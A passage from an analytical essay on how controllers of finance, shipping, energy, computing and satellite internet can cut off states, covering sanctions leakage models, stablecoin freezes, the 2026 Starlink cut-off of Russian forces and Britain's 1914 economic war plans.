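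The coalition's smaller share alone would have cut its power by about a third under the formula. The rest of the fall came from substitution, as Russia used less foreign finance. The evidence is also shaky. Other data series give different figures for Russia's purchases, and one shows the coalition's share falling only slightly. China and Russia also both have reasons to hide payments between them.

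The alternative supplier does not gain the power that the coalition loses. If a coalition provides 90% of a country's foreign finance and China provides 10%, a cut-off by the coalition multiplies the price of foreign finance by 19, while a cut-off by China multiplies it by only 1.14. Each can therefore protect the target from the other.

The coalition already supplies more than 80 or 90% of foreign financial services in many countries. The main suppliers outside it are Singapore and offshore centres such as Bermuda, and Clayton and colleagues note that recruiting Singapore would considerably increase the coalition's power. But the benefit of closing the remaining gaps rises along with the difficulty, because the last holdouts are the hardest to recruit.

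### The first months of a cut-off

A target has far fewer options at the start. Bhattathiripad and Veetil model this short run, in which prices do not move and producers still need inputs in roughly the old proportions. They use 2022 data on 50 industries in 80 economies to calculate what would happen if each of the 3,160 possible pairs of countries stopped trading with each other.

The model separates trade that evades a ban from trade that moves to a new partner. It assumes that 10 of every 100 units of banned trade evade the ban. Of the other 90, 63 find a new buyer or seller and 27 are lost. For the country that needs the goods, both the 10 and the 63 count as leakage, so leakage is 73% of what the banned partner used to supply.

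Even so, the losses can be large as a share of economic activity (the total sales of all industries, a broader measure than national income). Belarus would lose 14.2% if it stopped trading with Russia, Vietnam 11.5% without China, and Canada 9.3% without the United States. The United States would lose 1.0% without Canada. In the median pair of countries, one side's percentage loss is 4.4 times the other's.

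Stopping evasion would add little to these losses. They scale with the amount of trade that does not evade the ban, so raising that amount from 90 to 100 units would increase Belarus's loss from 14.2% to about 16%. Stopping the target from finding new partners would add much more, because losses rise almost in proportion to the share of displaced trade that finds no new partner. If that pattern held as that share rose from 30% to 100%, losses would more than triple.

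The pattern would probably break down before control reached 100 percent, and losses would rise faster. Under the paper's usual assumptions, a producer can still get at least 73% of the amount it used to buy of any input, unless its remaining suppliers run short themselves. So we can learn little from the country results about what happens when an input almost disappears.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil's production formula can fill this gap. Suppose a factory spends half its budget on inputs from other firms, and a tenth of that half on one imported material, which it has no stocks of and cannot buy at home. They assume an elasticity of 0.5 between different kinds of input. If all the other inputs keep arriving, the formula gives the following results.

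| Share of the material that still arrives | Factory's output |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 15% | 78% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0% | 0% |

The factory loses 5% of its original output when it loses the first half of the material, and 51% when it loses the last 5%. A smuggler who brings in one crate out of every twenty therefore keeps half the factory running, even though the material was only 5% of the factory's original budget.

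In both models, the last few per cent of control can matter most when replacements are poor, but the models differ on how common that condition is. In the short-run model, every producer needs at least some of each kind of input it normally uses. In the medium-run model, under its main assumptions, a country can produce without foreign goods but not without foreign finance.

The results also depend on how narrowly one defines an input. Bhattathiripad and Veetil treat all the products of an industry as interchangeable, so any electronic part can replace any other, but a factory may need one specific chip. Clayton and colleagues find that the American coalition's controlled share is close to 100% in more sectors when they split the economy into 45 sectors. They expect that data on individual products would show many shares near 0 or 100%. A coalition can therefore have complete control of some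 products while its average share is moderate.

### Stocks and time

Neither model includes stocks, which can postpone the harm for a long time. The number of months a stock lasts is its size divided by the difference between monthly use and what still arrives each month. Suppose a country has enough fuel for six months of normal use and rations it to 20% of normal use. With no leakage, the fuel lasts 30 months. If leakage supplies 5% of normal use, it lasts 40 months, and at 10% it lasts 60. At 20%, the stock never runs out.

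Leakage of 10% therefore doubles the time that this country can hold out. Without rationing, the same leakage would extend that time from six months to less than seven. A small leak helps a target most when the target has already cut its use close to what the leak supplies.

Substitutes also improve with time. In the first week a factory can use only what is in its warehouse. After a year it may have found another supplier, and after several years it may have redesigned its product. A stock helps partly by covering the period before these replacements are ready. If it runs out before then, the target faces the steep losses of the short-run model instead of the milder ones estimated for the medium run.

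Stockpiles protect against some losses much better than others. People can store fuel, grain and spare parts for months, but they can store only a little of the electricity a country uses. They can keep cash, but they can't stockpile payment clearing. A controller that switched off a grid or a payment network would therefore do harm within hours, while a fuel embargo might take months.

### Are any goods indispensable?

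The economist Mancur Olson argued that very few goods are indispensable. In *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) he studied Britain's food supply during the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars, when its enemies tried to cut off its imports. Britain could change what it grew and ate, even though food seems essential and the country depended heavily on imports by the twentieth century. Farmers ploughed up pasture to plant grain and potatoes, which feed more people per acre than livestock does. Millers also left more of each grain in the flour, so the same wheat made more bread.

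Olson argues that people need what a good does for them, and that another good can usually do much of the same job. People need calories, but not necessarily from wheat or beef. A shortage also hits the least valuable uses first. When grain is scarce, a country can feed less of it to animals and brew less beer before anyone goes without bread. On this view, the short-run model's assumption that every kind of input is indispensable is wrong, at least once people have had time to adjust.

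Olson's cases are better evidence about partial denial than about near-total denial. Food kept reaching Britain by sea in both world wars, so the country never had to live on its harvest alone. His argument also works best when the target loses one good and keeps its substitutes. Replacing imported wheat with home-grown potatoes takes fuel for tractors, trains to carry the crop and a way to pay the farmers. Britain kept control of all three, and its government could use them to organise the change.

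## What can a controller of finance, logistics, energy or computing actually shut off?

A controller can shut off services more completely than goods. Once a seller has delivered a barrel of oil or a computer chip, the buyer can store it, resell it or take it across a border. Users of electricity, payment clearing or satellite internet depend on continuous supply, which the provider can stop at any moment. Finance, logistics, energy and computing all involve both goods and services, so a controller could cut off some parts of each sector almost completely, while other parts would still leak.

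An embargo on pumps has to stop them at every border, and a pump that gets through may run for years. A service provider only has to stop serving the target, but it must know who its customers are. If a sanctioned firm opens an account in someone else's name, the bank will keep serving it. People get around a refusal of service mainly by using false identities or finding another provider.

A provider can refuse users through a blacklist or a whitelist. With a blacklist, it serves everyone except named users, so a refused user can return under a new name. The Russian crypto exchange Garantex escaped EU sanctions in much this way when its business moved to other firms. With a whitelist, the provider serves only users it has approved in advance, so a new name doesn't help and an evader has to obtain approval by fraud or bribery. A whitelist also cuts off legitimate users who have not registered.

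Some goods need a service to work. Smugglers can carry a satellite terminal over a border in a car, but it is useless without a signal. A controller that failed to stop the terminal at the border can still cut off its signal afterwards.

### Finance

The political scientists Farrell and Newman explain in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) how states can coerce others through economic networks. Large networks tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other members. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it or cut others off from the network. Farrell and Newman call these the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs domestic laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub.

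"Weaponized Interdependence" (Farrell and Newman, 2019) compares financial messaging with the internet. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies could both monitor other countries and cut them off, if they agreed to do so. On the internet, the United States could collect information without its allies' consent, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering companies to cut off other states. A country can therefore host a network's hubs without being able to use them to cut others off.

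Farrell and Newman argued against liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected networks to have several hubs and the imbalances between countries to shrink over time. Russia's new messaging system for banks was a step in that direction. But Clayton and his co-authors estimate that the American coalition still supplied most of the average country's foreign financial services in 2019.

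SWIFT carries payment messages between more than 11,000 financial institutions, but it doesn't move the money. A bank that loses access can still send payment instructions by other means, though less conveniently. Dollar clearing, the settling of dollar payments between banks, is harder to avoid. A foreign bank usually needs an account at a bank in the United States to do it, so most international dollar payments pass through a bank that American officials can punish. That bank sees the names on the payment and can reject it. The Bank for International Settlements found that the dollar was on one side of 89% of currency trades in April 2025.

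Payments in currencies other than the dollar avoid American banks, as did Iran's gold trade. Sanctions also leak through front companies, because a bank sees the company's name but may not know who owns it.

The United States can sometimes use a shared chokepoint over its allies' objections. In May 2018 it withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and brought back sanctions, many of which applied to foreign firms, even those with no presence in America. European governments protested, but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks that November.

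### Frozen stablecoins

Stablecoins are crypto tokens that their issuers try to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Two of them, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, make up more than 80% of a market worth about $320 billion in April 2026. Each issuer can freeze its tokens at any address, which is roughly like an account. Every transfer is also visible on a public ledger, so the issuers can see and block more than most controllers in finance can.

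*Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examines how well these freezes worked on Ethereum from November 2017 to August 2025. Its sample excludes addresses that issuers later unfroze, shared services and addresses that never held any of the tokens, which leaves 1,990 USDT addresses and 123 USDC addresses. The freezes caught about $1.5 billion, but 7.3% of the USDT addresses and 18.7% of the USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect. Another 12.6% and 5.7%, respectively, held less than $1,000.

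A freeze can come too late because it is itself a transaction on the blockchain. Block producers, who decide the order of transactions, generally put those that pay more first. If a freeze and a transfer arrive together, the owner of the tokens can pay more to have the transfer go first. Some owners of USDT also get a warning, because several people at Tether have to sign off on a freeze and the first signature appears on the public ledger before the freeze takes effect.

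But such races were rare. Wu and colleagues grouped transfers that happened close together into episodes, and kept those that moved at least $1,000 and at least a tenth of the tokens available at the address. The table adds their figures for both tokens.

| Time between the last transfer and the freeze | Episodes | Amount moved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 minutes | 9 | $26 million |
| 4 minutes to 26.5 hours | 504 | $181 million |
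| 26.5 hours to 88 days | 6,331 | $1.63 billion |

About $1.8 billion left the addresses in the 88 days before they were frozen, more than the freezes stopped. Some of this was probably ordinary spending, and money that passed through several frozen addresses may be counted more than once, so the amount of evasion could be much lower.

An issuer that also controlled the order of transactions would have won the nine races, but those races account for only 1.4% of the money that left. To catch more of the money, the issuer would have had to identify the owners days or weeks earlier, or freeze addresses on weaker suspicion. Only 41 of the 2,113 addresses could be linked directly to the US Treasury's public sanctions list, so most owners were not reacting to being listed there.

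Much of the money also stayed in places where someone could have refused it. Of the $4.05 billion the addresses had ever sent, at least $309 million went to exchanges that follow financial regulations, such as Binance and Coinbase. Less than 1% went to mixers and similar services that hide where money comes from. Wu and colleagues conclude that the owners cared more about being able to spend the money than about hiding it.

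### Logistics

A few firms dominate parts of the shipping industry. The ten largest container lines operate more than 80% of the world's container capacity. The twelve insurers in the International Group of P&I Clubs cover about 90% of ocean-going tonnage against liabilities such as oil spills.

Insurers can withdraw a ship's cover, and many ports turn away ships without insurance they recognise. The G7 used this power in its price cap on Russian oil, which allowed Western insurers to cover a cargo only if it was sold at or below the cap. The measure leaked because each port state decides which insurance to accept. India approved Russian insurers, and Russia moved much of its oil on old tankers with obscure owners. The EU can bar those tankers from its own ports, but not from ports in India or China.

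Port operators can refuse a particular ship or a container whose papers name a sanctioned firm, but not goods they fail to recognise as breaching sanctions, such as those declared under a false destination. Inspecting every container would catch more of these goods but delay everyone's trade.

Controllers can see large ships fairly well. International rules require these ships to carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position. Crews can switch the transponder off or send a false position, as some did in the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Satellite images can still show where such a ship is, but not who owns its cargo, and relabelled Iranian crude reaches China despite years of surveillance.

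### Energy

Oil gets past sanctions easily because tankers can take it to any port with the right equipment and buyers can store it. Net oil importers in the International Energy Agency must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. A country that halved its need for imported oil could make such a stock last about six months, even if no oil got through.

Pipeline gas is harder to replace quickly because the pipe has fixed ends and gas takes more space and equipment to store. Russian pipelines supplied more than 40% of the EU's gas imports in 2021. Russia cut most of these deliveries in 2022, and by 2024 the share was about 11%. Prices rose sharply, but European countries avoided running out by importing liquefied gas by ship, buying more from other suppliers such as Norway, and using less.

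Electricity is the clearest example of an energy service that a controller can shut off, because users can store so little of it. A grid operator can cut off a district within seconds. If households have smart meters with remote switches, the operator can also see each household's use and disconnect one without cutting off its neighbours. Without such meters, the operator has to switch off a whole line, including any hospital or police station on it.

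No single operator could switch off the world's electricity, because grids are national or regional. The mainland United States has three main grids, with only limited links between them. Countries can also change grids. In February 2025 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from a grid that Moscow controlled and joined the continental European grid the next day. But they had spent years building the necessary links and equipment, so a country that lost its supply without warning could not switch so quickly.

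A state that doesn't operate a grid has to damage it to cut off electricity. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* describes a Russian attack on Ukraine's energy system on 7 February 2026 with 408 drones and 39 missiles. Ukraine reported shooting down most of them, but the attack seriously damaged two thermal power plants and hit a substation used to import electricity from Hungary. Most Ukrainian regions had emergency power cuts.

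An operator could have caused cuts like these without using weapons, and could then have restored the supply in return for a concession. A state that has wrecked a power plant cannot quickly turn it back on, so control is much better suited than bombing to forcing concessions from a society.

### Chips and cloud computing

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced computer chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. The United States restricts sales of these chips to China, but it knows much more about the first buyer than about later ones. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department accused one smuggling network of exporting or trying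 to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

The estimate's wide range shows how poorly outsiders can measure this leakage. The estimate also leaves out Chinese firms that use chips in foreign data centres without importing them.

Cloud computing, in which customers rent computers over the internet, is much easier to cut off. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have a little over 60% of the market, and each can close an account within minutes. In July 2025, after the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended its services to the company. Nayara went to court in India, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. The case shows that a provider can act faster than any border official, and that the customer's government may be able to resist.

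Cloud providers see who pays, where users connect from and how much computing they use. A banned firm can still rent computing through a subsidiary or front company, or from a provider in another country. It can also run its own servers if it has the chips.

Some American lawmakers want to make smuggled chips easier to find. The Chip Security Act, a bill that senators introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. That December, Nvidia said it had built location-verification software that customers could choose to install.

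One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message. Suppose a server in Singapore sends a chip a coded question and gets the answer 10 milliseconds later. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delaying the answer only makes the chip seem further away, and its owner cannot speed up the signal. The test fails if the owner can copy the chip's secret code to another computer near the server.

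Verification alone would not stop a smuggled chip from working, since its owner could block the verification messages and keep using it. To be able to shut the chip off, its maker would have to design it to stop working unless its permission was regularly renewed. The chip would then depend on a continuing service, as a satellite terminal does.

### The Starlink cut-off

Starlink, a satellite internet network run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, shows how much that dependence matters. A user needs a terminal, a small dish that connects to satellites passing overhead. SpaceX has more than 10,000 satellites and decides which terminals they serve.

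Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink since 2022. SpaceX has never officially sold it in Russia, but Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, describes reports from 2024 that terminals were reaching Russian troops through third countries, a common way around export restrictions, and that front men had registered them. The troops used them for internet access at the front and to relay drone video.

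Late in 2025 Russian units began mounting Starlink terminals on drones. The Molniya, a cheap drone made partly of plywood and foam, has an average range of about 30 kilometres. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) reports that Starlink let Russian pilots steer such drones in real time against vehicles up to 100 kilometres behind the front, and that Ukrainian jamming had little effect.

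SpaceX then restricted the service at Ukraine's request. It cut the connection of terminals moving faster than roughly 75 to 90 kilometres an hour, which is below the cruising speed of many strike drones. On 1 February 2026 it began blocking Russian users. The next day the Ukrainian government adopted a whitelist that allowed only verified terminals to work in Ukraine. Soldiers registered theirs through DELTA, a military communications platform, and civilians used Diia, a government portal. On 5 February Ukraine's defence minister announced that the first approved terminals were working and that Russian ones were blocked.

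In TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*, a Ukrainian soldier said that the whitelist also cut off some Ukrainian military terminals because nobody had registered them yet. The government updated the list only once a day. But OSW reports that most Ukrainian users registered in time and that the army had no serious problems.

### Effects on the battlefield

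Ukrainian officials claimed that the effect was enormous. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence ministry, called it a disaster for Russia and said that command of its troops had broken down. A Ukrainian government communications centre claimed that Russian assaults had stopped. Several Russian military bloggers also complained of serious problems, and their complaints are stronger evidence because they had less reason to exaggerate a Ukrainian success. Some of the most dramatic claims have no independent support. For example, TWZ could not verify a partisan group's report that 12 Russian soldiers had died when their own side fired on them.

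More cautious accounts describe a partial loss. OSW reports that Russian troops mainly used older means of communication for several days, which some sources said limited their activity. A spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces said on 17 February that Russia was making fewer short-range drone strikes in the Zaporizhzhia area but dropping more glide bombs. The Institute for the Study of War noted that Rubikon, a Russian drone unit, stopped giving the locations of its strikes after 4 February. This fits a loss of range, but the unit could have had other reasons. Kolomychenko expected only inconvenience and inefficiency, because Russian troops still had radios and fibre-optic cables.

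Ukrainian troops also regained 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, more than in any comparable period since June 2023, according to Institute data cited in blue News' *Ukraine recaptures more territory in just a few days*. Russia had taken 244 square kilometres in all of December. The Institute said the counterattacks were "likely" taking advantage of the cut-off. By May the total had reached about 400 square kilometres, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Fakti.bg's *Satellite War* (2026).

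The timing supports the Institute's view, but the cut-off was not the only possible cause. Most of the gains were in one area east of Zaporizhzhia, where Ukraine had attacked on 8 and 9 February, so the choice of target and the strength of the attack also mattered. Russian troops were still advancing near Sloviansk that week. On 10 February Russia's internet regulator also began slowing the messaging app Telegram, which many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone video. The regulator later postponed the restrictions in the war zone.

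Even if the cut-off caused the whole advance, the advance covered only 201 square kilometres, about 0.03% of Ukraine. Denying the service helped win local battles and made long-range strikes harder, but Russia did not end its invasion.

### Buying a way onto the whitelist

Russia responded by trying to get its terminals approved. As early as 10 February, Ukrainian officials said that Russian forces were blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into registering terminals in their own names, according to Antena 3's *Cel mai rapid avans al armatei ucrainene*. Russian handlers also offered people money to register terminals. UNN's *SBU detained two Ukrainians for registering Starlink for occupiers* gives the price as $30 in a February case. Korabelov.info's *Starlink for the occupiers for $100* (2026) gives a price of $100 in June and reports that the handlers found eight people, aged 18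 to 44, through Telegram channels advertising easy earnings. The eight faced sentences of between ten years and life.

Ukraine's security service (SBU or SSU) says that some schemes were much larger. The Public's *The SBU has blocked over 1,000 Starlink satellites intended for Russia* describes one that registered more than 1,000 terminals. Its suspected organiser first registered one terminal in his own name, then a Russian handler told him to recruit as many people as possible. The service says that in another scheme, which registered 76 terminals, two agents used forged passports and a post office employee's help to avoid the checks.

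Ukraine's security service says it blocked all the Starlink terminals registered for Russia in these schemes. It was still announcing arrests in August, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026).

These reports show that the whitelist leaked, but not by how much. They come from the service responsible for stopping the fraud and do not cover schemes it never found. It is also unknown how many terminals Russia had before February. Ukrainian hackers and their partners had gathered data on 2,420 of them by 12 February, so a scheme with 1,000 registrations was not trivial. How much the scheme helped Russia depends on how long those terminals worked before the service found them.

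Customs officers usually can't reach a smuggled pump once it has crossed the border, but SpaceX and Ukraine could block a fraudulently registered terminal months later. Russia then needed another false identity. According to Kyiv Independent's *'Don't believe in fairy tales'*, Ukrainian forces also exploited the need for approvals by tricking Russian units that wanted to register terminals into giving away their positions or donating to Ukrainian units.

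### Slower satellites and a Russian replacement

From 9 February Russia sent the front large numbers of terminals that used its own Yamal and Express satellites. These are geostationary satellites, which stay about 36,000 kilometres above a fixed point on the equator, so a signal takes about 0.24 seconds to go up and back down. If a drone's video and the pilot's commands both travel this way, the drone takes almost half a second to respond, even if the pilot reacts instantly. At 100 kilometres an hour it travels about 13 metres in that time. With a Starlink satellite 550 kilometres overhead, the same two trips take less than a hundredth of a second, not counting delays on the ground.

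Russian units also used mesh networks, in which drones relay signals to one another. These resist jamming because the signal can take several paths, but they carry less data than satellites, and the relay drones have to land when their batteries run down. Other units went back to ordinary radio. A Ukrainian deputy battalion commander told the Kyiv Independent that he could now intercept messages from Russian drone pilots. The substitutes slowed Russia down and gave Ukraine information.

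A Ukrainian drone commander estimated in February that Russia would need about six months to find a proper alternative to Starlink. The main candidate was Rassvet, a network of low-orbit satellites that Bureau 1440, a Russian company, had been developing for years. Bureau 1440 launched the first 16 operational satellites in March and a second batch in July. By the end of July, 12 of the first batch were at working altitude, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's Starlink rival Rassvet is operational over Ukraine* (2026). They gave Russian forces two or three usable periods a day over Ukraine, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes, when the forces could reportedly control strike drones.

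That is between 8 and 19% of the day, which can be enough for a planned drone attack but not for soldiers who need to communicate at any time. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia lost access to Starlink and is building a replacement* reports that up to 40 satellites were in orbit in August and that Beskrestnov estimates continuous service would take 200 to 250. Bureau 1440 plans to have 250 in 2027. In early November, Ukrainian military intelligence told Reuters that Russia was already using Rassvet to make its drone attacks more accurate, though coverage still had gaps.

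SpaceX cannot refuse Russia access to Rassvet, Russia's own satellite internet network. Ukraine's allies can restrict the supply of components, and the EU has already sanctioned the programme. Ukraine could also attack the ground stations that connect the satellites to the internet, which are large and hard to hide. A space engineer quoted in RFE/RL's *'Russian Starlink' Is Fast Becoming A Reality* points out that Russia can't easily do the same, because Starlink serves Ukraine from stations in Poland, Lithuania and Turkey, all NATO members.

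Russia therefore lost most of its access within days and had a partial replacement about six months later. Unlike most countries, it could build one because it already had rockets, satellite engineers and a programme under way.

### Limits on Ukraine's own access

Ukraine's forces met a similar restriction in October 2026. The midrange drones they sent against Russian supply lines in occupied territory relied on Starshield, a version of Starlink for governments and armed forces that was exempt from the low speed limit on ordinary terminals. In mid-October they found that their Starshield terminals stopped working above 100 miles (160 kilometres) an hour. Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that normal service had returned, according to The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026).

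Outsiders could not easily tell who had decided to restrict the service. Cybernews' *Here’s how Starlink disruptions harmed Ukraine’s defenses* (2026) reports that Musk said he had ordered the restriction, while The Indian Express reports that he denied responsibility for the limits on Starshield. An analyst quoted in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* blamed the American government customer that pays for the service. At the time, the Trump administration was pressing Ukraine to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, but nobody has shown that the restriction was part of that pressure.

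The measured harm was small. The Institute for the Study of War found that Ukraine intercepted about 74% of Russia's jet-powered drones during the Starlink speed limit, down from 77% before. A difference that small over ten days could be due to chance, and Ukraine still had other air defences. Musk said Ukraine's front line would collapse immediately if Starlink were turned off. A speed limit is a poor test of that claim, but Russia's front did not collapse when it lost Starlink in February.

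Since 10 November Ukrainian units have again reported a speed limit of 100 miles an hour on using SpaceX's Starlink over Russian-occupied territory. Pilots interviewed in *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, say they lose more drones and need more to hit each target. Some units have turned to HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service, which also works inside Russia but needs specialists present during missions. Many Ukrainian drones are designed for Starlink, and changing them often means sending them back to the manufacturer.

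## Does controlling several systems together close more gaps than controlling one?

Joint control can close gaps that control of one system leaves open, because traders who avoid the controller's banks may still need its ships. It can also deter third parties that could cope with losing one service but not several. It adds little against evaders who already avoid all the systems. The closest historical attempt at joint control is Britain's economic war against Germany from 1914, which leaked badly for about two years and became tight only after neutral countries cut their own trade with Germany.

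### Cutting every route

Researchers call the problem of stopping traffic through a network "network interdiction". An attacker chooses which links to cut, and the traffic moves to the best route that is still open. Traffic stops completely only when the attacker has cut every route. But a route may need several services, such as a ship and a bank payment, and it fails if the controller refuses any one of them.

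Suppose a country receives 100 units of supply a month by four routes. The table shows what still arrives under each kind of control.

| Route | No control | Finance controlled | Shipping controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea, with bank payment | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sea, with barter | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Land, with bank payment | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Land, with barter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
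| Total | 100 | 25 | 25 | 10 |

If a controller of finance also takes over shipping, leakage falls from 25% to 10%. Control of shipping alone would have stopped 75 of every 100 units, but here it stops only 15 more, because the other 60 also needed a bank and control of finance had already stopped them. Those 15 units may still matter a lot, since harm usually grows faster as control nears 100%.

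The benefit of joint control depends on whether goods that avoid one system also avoid the others. Suppose 75 units of smuggled goods came by sea and were paid for through banks, while 25 came by land and were bartered. Controlling ports or banks alone would leave 25 units, and so would controlling both. If 50 units came by sea with bank payment, 25 by sea with barter and 25 by land with bank payment, controlling either system alone would still leave 25, but controlling both would leave none. So we can't work out the leakage under joint control from the leakage under control of each system alone. The first case is quite likely, because a smuggler who hides from banks has good reason to hide from ports and insurers too.

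Trade also shifts to whatever routes stay open, and this would happen under control of finance alone as well as under joint control. If both barter routes doubled, finance alone would leave 50 units and joint control would leave 20, so adding shipping would stop 30. Counting the shift only under joint control understates this benefit. Barter by land would grow from 10 units to 20 while finance alone still left 25, so the gain from adding shipping would appear to fall from 15 units to 5.

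The spare capacity of the last open route therefore matters more than the amount it used to carry. If it has plenty, the controller raises the price of goods but doesn't limit their quantity, and leakage is whatever the target can afford to buy at the price of the cheapest open route. Suppose barter by sea adds 10% to the cost of goods, bank payment by land adds 15% and barter by land adds 40%. Controlling finance then raises the target's costs by 10%, controlling shipping raises them by 15% and controlling both raises them by 40%.

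### Threatening several losses at once

A controller can also close a route by making third parties afraid to use it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* that a dominant state gets its economic power from joint threats, which punish a firm in many relationships for what it does in one. For example, a firm might lose access to both dollar payments and semiconductors.

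In the paper's model, a firm receives inputs from its suppliers and then either pays or defaults. A supplier never deals again with a firm that defaults on it, so each supplier extends only as much credit as the firm would lose by being cut off. Suppose the firm's future business is worth 10 with two suppliers, 8 with one and nothing with neither. Defaulting on one supplier costs the firm 2, so each will extend up to 2, or 4 in total. If both would leave when the firm defaulted on either, defaulting would cost it 10, and they could safely extend 10 in total.

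The firm gains from the extra credit, and the state that arranged the joint threat can demand something in return, such as an end to business with a sanctioned country. The firm agrees if the demand costs it less than it gains. In the main version of the model, a firm that refuses goes back to dealing with each supplier separately. Clayton and colleagues consider the harsher threat of cutting off firms that refuse only in an appendix.

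The same numbers show why the harsher threat could deter sanctions-busting. A firm that earns 5 from trade with the target will keep trading if it would lose one supplier, which costs it 2, but not if it would lose both, which costs it 10. Losing both costs more than twice as much as losing one because each supplier can partly replace the other. If the firm needed both suppliers to operate at all, losing one would already cost 10, and a joint threat would add nothing. So joint control adds the most power over firms that could replace one of the controller's services with another, and little over a bank that already can't do without dollar clearing.

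In the model, a state can threaten only firms with which it has a fairly direct relationship. A trader who drives pumps over a border and exchanges them for grain may have no such relationship. Joint threats can therefore leave this route open, as joint control of finance and shipping does.

A controller might reach such traders through their government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares threats against individual firms with threats against a whole country. Suppose some traders earn 3 from supplying the target and would lose only 1 if the controller cut them off, so they keep trading. If the controller instead threatens to cut off the whole country, and the country's other firms would lose 20, the government has good reason to stop the traders itself. A controller of many systems can make this threat especially large.

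Pressing firms one by one has a different advantage. If European firms drop equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company, the equipment may become less useful to the firms that still have it. Each firm ignores this effect on the others, so together they concede more than their government would. But for stopping small traders, threatening the government looks more useful, provided it can control those traders. The model assumes this control, but many governments lack it, which is partly why smuggling is common.

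### The British plan

Before the First World War, Britain had the strongest navy and the largest merchant fleet. Its banks financed most world trade, including trade between other countries, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London insured much of the world's shipping. Traders also relied on British telegraph cables. In *Planning Armageddon* (2012), the historian Nicholas Lambert argues that the Admiralty, which ran the navy, planned to use all these systems together to paralyse Germany.

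In *Roundtable Review*, a discussion of Lambert's book, Epstein, Brobst and colleagues (2014) explain why refusing Germany ships, credit, insurance and communications seemed better to British planners than an ordinary blockade. The navy could stop a cargo, but its owners could sell it or change its destination by telegraph while it was at sea, which made it hard to prove that the cargo was for Germany. If Britain refused these services, it would not have to trace every cargo. The planners also thought that a financial panic in 1907 had shown how quickly a shock could spread through the world economy.

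According to Lambert, the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on strategy, endorsed the plan in December 1912. The government also authorized the Admiralty in advance to start parts of it as soon as war broke out. The planners hoped that Germany's economy would collapse fast enough to end the war without a large British army in France.

Other historians reject this reading. *Failing to Prepare for the Great War*, an article on British planning before 1914, argues that the Admiralty wanted to attack German trade mainly to lure the German fleet into battle. The naval war plans of 1908 included the idea of stirring up German public opinion to force the navy to respond. In March 1913 the chief of the naval war staff again described economic pressure as a way to make the German fleet seek battle. In *Naval Blockade (of Germany)*, Kramer (2020) says that evidence of a plan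 for quick economic victory is sparse and that Lambert's argument depends on ignoring most of the documents. The reviewers in the roundtable, however, all praised Lambert's archival research.

According to Lambert, Britain began a joint cut-off and then abandoned it, while his critics say Britain never had a strategy of winning the war that way. Britain did not sustain a joint cut-off, so we can't tell from either account whether doing so would have defeated Germany.

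### Why Britain held back

Support for the campaign began to crumble within weeks of its start in August 1914, according to Epstein and colleagues. The government had relaxed most of the campaign by the end of that month. In October it allowed goods through to neutral ports, and many of those goods went on to Germany.

The most powerful protest came from the United States. Southern farmers had borrowed to grow cotton and needed to sell the crop to repay their loans, but they suddenly couldn't find ships to take it to Europe. American officials feared mass defaults at home and a shortage of the foreign currency needed to pay debts abroad. President Woodrow Wilson's party depended on southern voters and faced elections in three months. Wilson tried to put German ships sheltering in American ports under the American flag so they could carry the goods.

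Britain had reason to listen, as Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, had told the fleet two weeks into the war that it was "of prime importance" to keep the United States as a friendly neutral. The cotton crisis also shows how blunt the British measures were. The disruption to shipping hurt cotton farmers, with whom Britain had no quarrel, before it did much visible harm to Germany.

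The measures threatened Britain too. In 1912 the Treasury and the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, had warned an official enquiry that Germany was Britain's best customer. They argued that Britain needed income from trade to pay for a war and might damage its own finances as much as German industry. They also noted that Britain had gained from continuing to trade with Russia during the Crimean War. Some officials thought selling Germany luxuries such as coffee and cocoa would help Britain, because Germany would spend foreign currency that it could otherwise use for war supplies.

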